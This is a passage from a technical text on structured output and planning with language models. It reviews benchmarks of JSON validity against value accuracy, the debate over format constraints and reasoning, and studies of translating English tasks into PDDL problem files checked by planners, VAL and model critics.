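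The constraint can make generation faster. On the function calls, Guidance took about 6 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 for the model alone, because it filled in text that the schema had already determined.

### Valid records with wrong values

Many tests of structured output hardly check whether the values are correct. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,035 examples in 18 formats. For JSON and other text formats, 20 per cent of the score depends on whether the output parses and 80 per cent on whether it has the expected elements. One task asks for a record of a fictional scientific article, and the score depends on whether fields such as the second author's affiliation exist. The article is invented, so there is no source text to check the values against. The *StructEval* project page reports scores above 90 per cent for writing JSON but only 35.8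 per cent for TOML, a less common format. High scores on such tasks show that models can write JSON well, but not that they can accurately copy details from a text, such as the day of a dinner.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) also checked every output value against a reference answer. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema. The main set has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages. They switched off the models' extra reasoning where they could.

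| Model | Fits the schema | Values exactly right | Whole record exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3% | 82.2% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.4 almost always produced a valid record, but fewer than half of its records matched the reference completely. Some mismatches weren't errors. The scoring counts "United States" as wrong when the reference has "American", and a correct list in a different order also loses points. One printed schema, for a question about whether two film directors share a nationality, requires a free-text "reasoning" field. A model that got both names, both nationalities and the yes-or-no answer right, but worded its reasoning differently, would score five out of six, or 83 per cent. Singh and colleagues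 don't say how many schemas have such a field, so the true error rate could be well below 17 per cent.

Other mismatches were real errors, as when a meeting transcript gave the target market as people aged 15 to 35 and a model wrote "25 to 35". If a model made a similar error in a price, a budget critic could not detect it. On 115 of these transcripts, which are much longer than the Wikipedia passages, the best model got only 23.7 per cent of the values exactly right.

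Singh and colleagues also repeated the transcript test with the schema enforced by the model's provider. A record that didn't fit the schema scored zero for its values, so dividing the value score by the share of valid records shows roughly how accurate the valid ones were:

| Model | Fits the schema, before → after | Values right, before → after | Values right in valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
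| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Both Gemini models produced more valid records with enforcement, but the values in those records were about as accurate as before. GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid records with enforcement, and the paper doesn't explain why.

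Tests on other material found the same gap. *ExtractBench* (2026) measures how well models convert PDF documents into JSON. In one subject area, 90 per cent of the output was valid but only 12.5 per cent passed. *LLMStructBench* (2026) also scores validity and accuracy separately. According to Singh and colleagues, it found that the choice of prompt mattered more than model size.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

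A planner can skip the separate conversion by writing JSON from the start, as the models in the follow-up travel study did. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether writing in JSON makes the answer worse.

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how output format affects the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and three other models. The reasoning tasks were school mathematics, tracking objects through a series of swaps, and joining the last letters of four names ("Last Letter"). On these tasks, accuracy was generally lower when the models had to answer in a structured format, and stricter formats usually lowered it more. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON answers were often as accurate as free text or more accurate.

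Some of the largest drops came from field order or parsing failures rather than from the format itself. On Last Letter, every reply GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before it had reasoned. Claude 3 Haiku's mathematics score fell from 86.5 to 23.4 per cent when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but about 60 per cent of its JSON answers to those problems didn't parse. With a strictly enforced schema, GPT-4o-mini lost only about three points in mathematics and one in object tracking, and gained three on Last Letter.

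The best-known reply came in November 2024 from .txt, a company that builds tools for constrained decoding. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt found that one of the JSON prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, a schema or any particular tool. He wrote a new prompt with the schema and a worked example, and ran Llama 3 8B on Last Letter with and without the constraint. The model scored 77 per cent with the constraint and 73 per cent without it. The test has only 150 questions, so the difference is six answers and could be chance. The result is still good evidence that the original score, below 10 per cent, was low mostly because of the prompt.

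Later studies measured the accuracy lost by asking for a format separately from the accuracy lost by enforcing it, and their results differ on which loss is larger. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse from 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy only a little, while enforcing a grammar lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

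The book attributes the size of this loss to the model, but the model can't be the whole explanation. Geng and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on the same kind of problem, with prompts based on Kurt's, and every engine slightly raised its score, from 80.1 per cent to between 81.6 and 83.8 per cent. The prompt, the schema or the engine's settings must account for much of the difference.

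Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement does no harm under certain conditions. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer in the required format without any constraint. At each step *t*, let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens, given that the answer has been correct so far. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each allowed token by *Z*ₜ, so the probability of the whole correct answer becomes

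*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

with one factor for every token in the answer. No factor can exceed 1, so the result is at least *P*. In the itinerary example, the chance of the right day rose from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer and that the model has already finished its reasoning. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that wants to write "89,000" where the schema allows only digits. The engine blocks the comma, and the model might go on to write "890000". Nothing is lost by Nguyen and colleagues' standard, because "89,000" would have failed anyway. But a person who would have understood "89,000" would now get the wrong number. The dispute is therefore partly about how strictly to judge the format of the unconstrained answer.

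In experiments on ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy was as high or higher with constraints when the prompt and format stayed the same. Reasoning inside JSON instead of in free text can still lower accuracy, by an amount that seems to depend on the model and the schema. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored no lower on average when they had to use a format. GPT-5.4-nano handled enforced JSON well, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points under enforced XML, where it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini solved 60 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text, 51 per cent in JSON mode and 34 per cent with a long schema in the prompt. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that models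 with fewer than three billion parameters are especially likely to give a wrong answer in a valid record.

### Reasoning first and converting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model work in free text and produce the structured version in a second call, as the LLM-Modulo travel planner did. In Lee and colleagues' tests, two calls did significantly better than one in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. Letting the model think at length before a single structured answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11.

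Weak models gain the most from drafting an answer freely before formatting it. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding*, in which the model writes a free draft, then a constrained answer based on it. This raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent. Working freely first doesn't always help, though. On Last Letter, Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B improved from 71.6 to 88.8 per cent when it reasoned before converting, while Qwen3-8B did better when it reasoned inside the JSON.

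A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches the constraint on. This adds only 5 to 20 tokens, but the trigger must be one that can't appear by accident during the reasoning.

### When the reformatter repairs the plan

A second call also gives the model a chance to change the answer. That can help with a mathematics problem, but a critic needs the plan as written, including its mistakes.

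A reformatter can silently repair an invalid plan. VAL rejects the five-step block plan from the NuSMV example, "pick up b, pick up a, stack b on c, pick up a, stack a on b", at the second step. A reformatter might treat the first "pick up a" as a slip and leave it out, which produces the correct four-step plan. VAL would then correctly accept the repaired plan, even though the original was invalid.

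Whether the reformatter's repair does harm depends on how the plan is used. The repair is useful if a robot carries out the structured version, because VAL has checked exactly what the robot will do. But a traveller who receives the original prose gets a plan that VAL hasn't checked. In a benchmark, the planner gets credit for the reformatter's work.

A strict schema can make silent repair more likely. Suppose the schema allows only restaurants in the database, and the plan names one that doesn't exist. The engine blocks the invented name, so the reformatter has to write a real one, and a critic looking for invented restaurants finds none. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the schema allows the correct output, and here the correct output contains the invented name. A builder can avoid this by making the field free text and letting the critic check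 the name.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often reformatters repair plans. The nearest measurements come from question answering. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract final answers from free text. Kurt took one set of their recorded answers to Last Letter, from Llama 3 8B, and scored it in three ways. A strict text pattern found the right answer in 35 per cent of cases, Claude in 57 per cent and a more flexible pattern in 61 per cent. Most of the extra answers he prints were fair readings, such as "e-S-S-E" for ESSE. The score for the same answers therefore varied by up to 26 points, depending on the extraction method.

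Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a second call meant to convert a free-text answer can also change it. On graduate-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 scored about eight points higher after conversion than in its original free text. Copying the answers alone could not add eight points, unless the scoring had missed some correct answers in the free text. The second prompt included the question along with the first answer, so the model could solve the problem again. This is a reason to give a plan's reformatter only the plan and the schema. If the prompt also includes the budget and the goal, the model could change the plan to fit them.

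A builder can also use an ordinary program instead of a model for the conversion. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tests models on planning problems with extra rules, such as keeping a green door locked throughout. The model being tested has to write each action in a fixed format, and a program maps the actions to PDDL for a validator. In one problem, OpenAI's o3 began with `pick purple_box_1 room_1`, although the agent wasn't facing the box. A reformatting model might have added the missing step of walking up to it, but the program left the plan unchanged, and the validator rejected it.

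However, LexiCon's program also makes repairs. It replaces any action that doesn't follow the format with the closest action in the domain, measured by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other). This is harmless when the planner has misspelled "toggle", but if the matching includes object names, it could also turn a nonexistent `red_ball_3` into `red_ball_1` and hide the planner's mistake. The program follows a fixed rule, so a researcher can log every replacement and count how many plans passed because of one. A stricter program would reject the line and have the planner rewrite it.

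## Turning task descriptions into planning language

A reformatter can also translate the task itself. The model turns an English description into a PDDL problem, and an ordinary planning program then finds the plan. This division works well because language models are good at reading English and planning programs are dependable once they have a correct problem file. But if the file states the wrong goal, VAL checks the plan against that goal and misses the error. GPT-5's translations into NuSMV carried a similar risk. In the tests below, people had already written the domain, the part that GPT-4 drafted in the study by Guan and colleagues. The model had to write only the problem, which consists of the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

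### A valid plan for the wrong goal

Here is a small Blocksworld task. Block b2 is on b3, b1 stands alone on the table, and the request is to turn each stack upside down. The correct result has b3 on b2 and leaves b1 where it is. Suppose a model gets the objects and starting facts right and writes one of these goals:

| Goal in the file | Parses | Planner and VAL | Matches the request |
|---|---|---|---|
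| `(and (on b3 b2) (ontable b2)` | no | nothing to solve | no usable goal |
| `(and (on b3 b2) (on b2 b3))` | yes | no plan exists | no |
| `(and (on b2 b3) (ontable b3) (ontable b1))` | yes | empty plan, valid | no |
| `(and (on b3 b1) (ontable b1) (ontable b2))` | yes | four actions, valid | no |
| `(and (on b3 b2) (ontable b2) (ontable b1))` | yes | four actions, valid | yes |

The third goal describes the blocks as they already stand, so the planner correctly returns an empty plan and VAL correctly accepts it. The plan for the fourth goal differs from the right plan only in its last action, which puts b3 on b1 instead of b2. No parser, planner or plan checker can detect either mistake, because the request to turn the stacks over appears only in the English text.

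### Comparing two problems as graphs

Researchers can test whether a translation is faithful by comparing it with a reference file known to be correct. A literal comparison would be too strict because one task can have many correct files. For example, the facts can come in any order, and a goal can leave out facts that follow from the others. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with a comparison that allows for such differences. It has 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems from three domains: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Floor Tile (robots paint tiles).

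Their definition of equivalence uses the set of all facts that could be true or false in a problem. Two problems with the same actions are equivalent if a one-to-one mapping *f* between their facts satisfies

*f*(starting state of problem 1) = starting state of problem 2

*f*(goal states of problem 1) = goal states of problem 2

and also carries the possible states and actions of one problem onto those of the other. The second condition concerns all the states that satisfy the goal, so the two files can list different goal facts. The program that checks equivalence works like this:

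1. It turns each problem into two graphs, one for the start and one for the goal. Every object and every fact becomes a node, and an edge joins each fact to each object it mentions. The edge's label records the predicate, the object's position in the fact, and whether the fact belongs to the start or the goal.
2. It settles the easy cases. If the numbers of objects differ or the starting graphs don't match, the problems are different. If everything already matches, they are equivalent.
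3. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
4. It joins each starting graph to its goal graph and looks for a matching of the nodes that preserves every edge and label.

The correct goal in the table lists three facts, which are that b3 is on b2, b2 is on the table, and b1 is on the table. Together they imply that b3 and b1 are clear and the hand is empty. Step 3 adds these three implied facts, so the short goal matches a reference that lists all six.

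Step 4 is needed to catch the goal that leaves the blocks as they started. Both that goal and the correct one ask for a tower of two blocks and a single block, so their goal graphs match if b2 and b3 swap roles. Once the graphs are joined, the swap no longer works, because in the correct goal the block that starts on top has to finish at the bottom. When a request doesn't specify which blocks to use, such as "make a tower of height 3", the program compares the starts and the goals separately and accepts any choice of blocks.

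Zuo and colleagues prove that the method is correct, and each comparison takes about 12 milliseconds. But someone has to work out the rules for step 3 by hand for each domain, so the benchmark covers only three domains.

### What the 2024 figures describe

Zuo and colleagues gave each model the English description and the domain, but no solved example. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1 per cent parsed and 94.4 per cent had a solution, but only 24.8 per cent were equivalent to the reference. About three quarters of the solvable files therefore described the wrong problem.

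*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations on this benchmark are faithful, but this range combines two models in different settings. The 34.2 per cent is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, after Zuo and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's training problems. Only 66.7 per cent of its files parsed, so the 34.2 per cent can't be paired with GPT-4o's 96 per cent parsing rate. Without the training, 16.8 per cent of Gemma's files were faithful.

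The overall scores are also plain averages of very different results:

| Model, without training on the benchmark | Blocksworld | Gripper | Floor Tile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 0% | 8.8% | 24.8% |
| o1-mini (750 problems) | 52.4% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.6% | 0.1% | 6.8% | 16.8% |

GPT-4o scored zero on Gripper in large part because it added types to objects, such as "ball" or "room". Many PDDL domains use types, but the benchmark's versions of Blocksworld and Gripper do not. The models kept adding them, and accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored types in the comparison. They suggest that the models were copying versions of these domains from their training data, where Gripper in particular often has types. Some of the failed files may therefore have described the right task with an unwanted label on each object. Adding types is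 still an error, because the model had the correct domain in its prompt, but it is different from stating the wrong goal.

Other models did little better in early 2025. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a random tenth of the dataset, again without examples. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote an equivalent problem about 32 per cent of the time. It managed about a third of the problems with up to 50 actions but only about a tenth of the longer ones. GPT-4o-mini's files parsed most often but were among the least often equivalent, so choosing a model by its syntax could have meant choosing one of the worst translators.

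*Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025), from the same month, reports a much higher score on Planetarium: 99.24 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters that wrote 16 candidates per problem. The same comparison lists a trained Gemma model at 98.8 per cent, while the best trained Gemma in the results above scored 34.2 per cent. The two sets of scores evidently come from different versions of the benchmark, so they should be compared with care.

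### A chain of checks and up to three attempts

In practice, nobody has a reference file for a new request. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a study from September 2026, tested what a builder could do without one. After the model has written a problem file, the file goes through four stages:

1. A parser reads it.
2. A domain checker confirms that the file declares every object it uses, and that every fact has a predicate from the domain with the right number and types of arguments.
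3. A planner looks for a plan, and VAL checks any plan it finds.
4. A language model acting as critic compares the file with the English description.

If any stage fails, the model gets its draft back with a list of faults and revises it. It has three attempts in total, and the loop stops early if a revision changes nothing. The researchers used the reference files only afterwards, for scoring.

VAL added no information to the planner's results. In every run, the share of files with a VAL-approved plan exactly matched the share for which the planner had found a plan, as expected, since both used the same generated file. Only the critic could detect a problem that was solvable but had the wrong goal.

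In the main runs, gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was both translator and critic. The problems came from Planetarium, AutoPlanBench (a benchmark that uses templates to generate its English descriptions from PDDL files) and six domains in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that can express time and numerical quantities. Each row of the table covers 56 to 60 problems. A file "matches" here if it contains exactly the same facts as the reference, apart from object names.

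| Problems | Accepted | Matched | Accepted without matching | Matched but not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| The same, with a solved example | 58.3% | 41.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | 77.2% | 84.2% | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| The same, with a solved example | 75.0% | 71.4% | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| AutoPlanBench: Depot, Logistics, Satellite | 41.7% | 56.7% | 3.3% | 18.3% |
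| The same, with a solved example | 48.3% | 65.0% | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| PDDL 2.1 | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, with a solved example | 73.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% | 0% |

On Planetarium without an example, the chain accepted 30 of 60 files. Only 16 of the 60 were equivalent to the reference by the graph comparison, so at least 14 of the 30 accepted files were unfaithful by that standard. The chain accepted 90 per cent of the Blocksworld files, 60 per cent of the Floor Tile files and none of the Gripper files. In Gripper, most of the critic's objections concerned where the balls were, which ones the robot was carrying and which grippers were free. Adding one solved example raised Gripper's acceptance rate to 50 per cent.

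On AutoPlanBench, the chain more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting files that matched the reference. AutoPlanBench's templates state each starting fact and goal fact, so they leave less to infer than Planetarium's summaries, which use phrases such as "stacked into 2 towers".

Repair made some translations worse. On Depot, Logistics and Satellite without an example, the number of translations that matched the reference fell from 40 to 34 out of 60 after the repair rounds, while the number of accepted files rose from 24 to 25. False criticism probably caused the drop, as it had also led GPT-4 to replace correct map colourings with wrong ones. Repair helped on Planetarium, where ten more files passed the chain and five more were equivalent to the reference.

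### How often the model critic was wrong

The researchers also read 24 of the files themselves, chosen from both the classical and the PDDL 2.1 problems, and judged whether each was faithful to the English text:

| | Critic accepted | Critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 17 faithful files | 9 | 8 |
| 7 unfaithful files | 3 | 4 |

The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. It agreed with the researchers on 13 files, whereas a critic that accepted everything would have agreed on 17. Its approval was very weak evidence that a file was faithful, since 75 per cent of the files it accepted were faithful, compared with 71 per cent of all 24. The sample is too small for precise error rates, but it gives no reason to trust this critic's verdicts.

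One of the rejected files described a crate as both clear and resting on another crate, which the critic flagged as a contradiction. In PDDL, "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate, so both facts can be true. The critic's prompt made acceptance the default when the automatic checks had succeeded, but the critic still rejected nearly half of the faithful files.

One of the accepted files came from a task in which a planetary rover had to deliver a soil sample and "minimize the recharge counter". In PDDL 2.1, this requirement belongs in a metric, a clause that names the quantity to minimise or maximise. The file had no metric, so a planner could return a plan with any number of recharges. The prompts probably contributed to this mistake, since the printed prompt for writing the file never mentions metrics and, according to the critic's prompt, a PDDL problem specifies "only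 objects, initial state, and goal". Every PDDL 2.1 reference file has a metric, so the same omission could explain many of the mismatches in that group.

### When a mismatch is an error

An appendix repeats the study with two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The results here are for the models without a solved example. The graph comparison is available only for Planetarium's three domains.

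| Problems | Translator | Accepted | Equivalent by graph comparison | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | gpt-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Planetarium | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 81.4% |
| Planetarium | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| Depot, Logistics, Satellite | GPT-5.5 | 100% | no test | 66.7% |
| Depot, Logistics, Satellite | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2% | no test | 61.0% |
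| PDDL 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | no test | 6.7% |
| PDDL 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.3% | no test | 25.0% |

All 60 of Claude's Planetarium files were faithful, 58 of them on the first attempt. GPT-4o's 24.8 per cent is therefore out of date as a description of what models can do on these domains. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the 2026 study used only 60 fairly small problems and the benchmark had been public for about two years.

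The Planetarium rows also show that exact matching can be misleading. Fourteen of Claude's files failed to match the reference exactly, but all 14 were equivalent to it. Such a file could, for example, state a goal with three facts instead of six. With gpt-4.1-mini, 48 files failed to match and only four were equivalent. GPT-5.5 had 11 mismatches, of which seven were harmless and four were real errors. The chain had accepted all four errors. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence of an error only when the translator is weak.

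For the other domains, the share of correct translations is somewhere between the exact-match rate and the acceptance rate. On Depot, Logistics and Satellite, a single solved example raised GPT-5.5's exact matches from 66.7 to 98.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 could apparently write these problems well but needed to see which facts the benchmark's files normally include. The earlier mismatches may still have mattered, since a missing fact can change a problem. In PDDL 2.1, a solved example raised GPT-5.5's matches only to 13.3 per cent and did not raise Claude's at all. The differences in the accepted files there could be trivial or as serious as the rover's missing metric, and the study's results can't show which.

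The graph comparison can also be stricter than a user needs. If the goal for the upside-down stacks were `(and (on b3 b2) (ontable b2))`, with no mention of b1, it would not be equivalent to the reference, because it would also allow b1 to end up on top of b3. But the shortest plan for that goal never moves b1 and is the right plan. To allow for this, the researchers suggest checking whether a plan for the generated problem also solves the reference problem, and the reverse. With a planner that returns the shortest plan, that test would pass the goal that omits b1 and fail the one that leaves the blocks alone. It could also pass a faulty file by luck, because a different planner might find a different plan for the same goal.

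### Translating only the goal

Models did much better when they had to write only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, studied video game testing, where a planner works out how to reach a situation that a tester wants to see. The starting state comes directly from the game, and an expert writes the domain once. The model receives the domain, a list of objects and a request such as "Fire the gun at least once, then reload it", and translates the request into a PDDL goal.

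The 90 requests came from employees of the researchers' company, and people with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of them. Forty-five of the requests had no correct translation. One was "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun", because the domain has no way to record the weapon used. For such requests, the model had to reply that the goal could not be expressed. A PDDL expert judged any goal that differed from the stored answers, so a correct goal in an unusual form still counted.

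| Model | Correct | Goals written for inexpressible requests (of 45) | Expressible requests refused (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |

(Balyo and colleagues call the errors in the third column false positives and those in the last column false negatives. Here those terms refer to a critic's verdicts.)

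The errors in the table account for nearly all the failures, since the percentages allow at most two more per model, so a model that attempted an expressible goal almost always got it right. Models more often erred by writing a goal for a request that had no translation. If a model turned the shotgun request into "the bot is eliminated", the planner could send the player in with a pistol, and the tester would believe the shotgun had worked.

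This happened more often with an early version of the prompt. Balyo and colleagues reduced it by listing the reasons a goal might be inexpressible. They also found that accuracy fell when the prompt contained a long problem file, so they replaced the file with the list of objects. They don't say whether they refined the prompt on the same 90 requests. If they did, accuracy on new requests would be somewhat lower.

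The best and worst models differ by only three requests out of 90, in a single run, so the test can't answer the question in the paper's title. Some requests also overlap, since all four for the parking domain describe the same arrangement of cars in slightly different words.

These scores are much higher than gpt-4.1-mini's on whole problems, mainly because the task omits the parts that caused the most trouble. The game supplies the starting facts and the prompt supplies the objects, so the model can't misplace a ball at the start or invent a type for it. A builder who can get the starting state from a database or a sensor has good reason to do so and leave only the goal to the model.

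### More objects, more facts to get right

When the model does have to write the starting state, larger problems are harder to translate. In June 2026, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues released NL-PDDL-Bench in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. It contains about 460,000 solvable problems from 13 domains, each with 1 to 40 objects, and templates turn each problem into English. The number of facts can grow much faster than the number of objects. If every pair of towns has a road, ten towns need 45 roads and 40 towns need 780. One missing road can make a delivery impossible.

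The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results say little about the strongest models. As the number of objects rose from 10 to 40, three measures fell for models without extra training:

| Measure | 10 objects | 40 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner finds a plan | about 13% | about 9% |
| Plan agrees with the reference plan | about 25% | about 9% |
| Overlap between the file's facts and the reference's | about 50% | about 26% |

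The overlap is the number of facts the two files share divided by the number that appear in either. The plan-agreement figure for 10 objects is puzzling. By the paper's definitions, a plan can agree with the reference only if the planner found one, and every test problem is solvable, so agreement should not exceed 13 per cent. The downward trend is more trustworthy than the individual values.

Jiang and colleagues also tested feedback from the planner. If a file didn't parse or had no solution, the model received the error messages and made small corrections, for up to five rounds. With feedback, planner success and plan agreement were both about 42 per cent at the largest sizes. Most of that gain probably came from training, because the models with feedback had also been trained on the benchmark. Across all sizes, training alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's planner success from 9.7 to 80.1 per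 cent, and feedback added 0.6 points. Feedback added 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.7 for a small DeepSeek model. It helped GPT-OSS-20B more, but only enough to reverse the decline that training had caused.

Planner feedback also misses errors that don't stop the planner from finding a plan. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which the model left out a connection between two places. No truck could make the journey, so the planner failed, and the feedback led the model to the missing connection. If there had been a longer route, the planner would have found a plan that used it, and the loop would have stopped with the connection still missing. The loop also accepts any change that makes the problem solvable, so a model could add a road that the description never mentioned.
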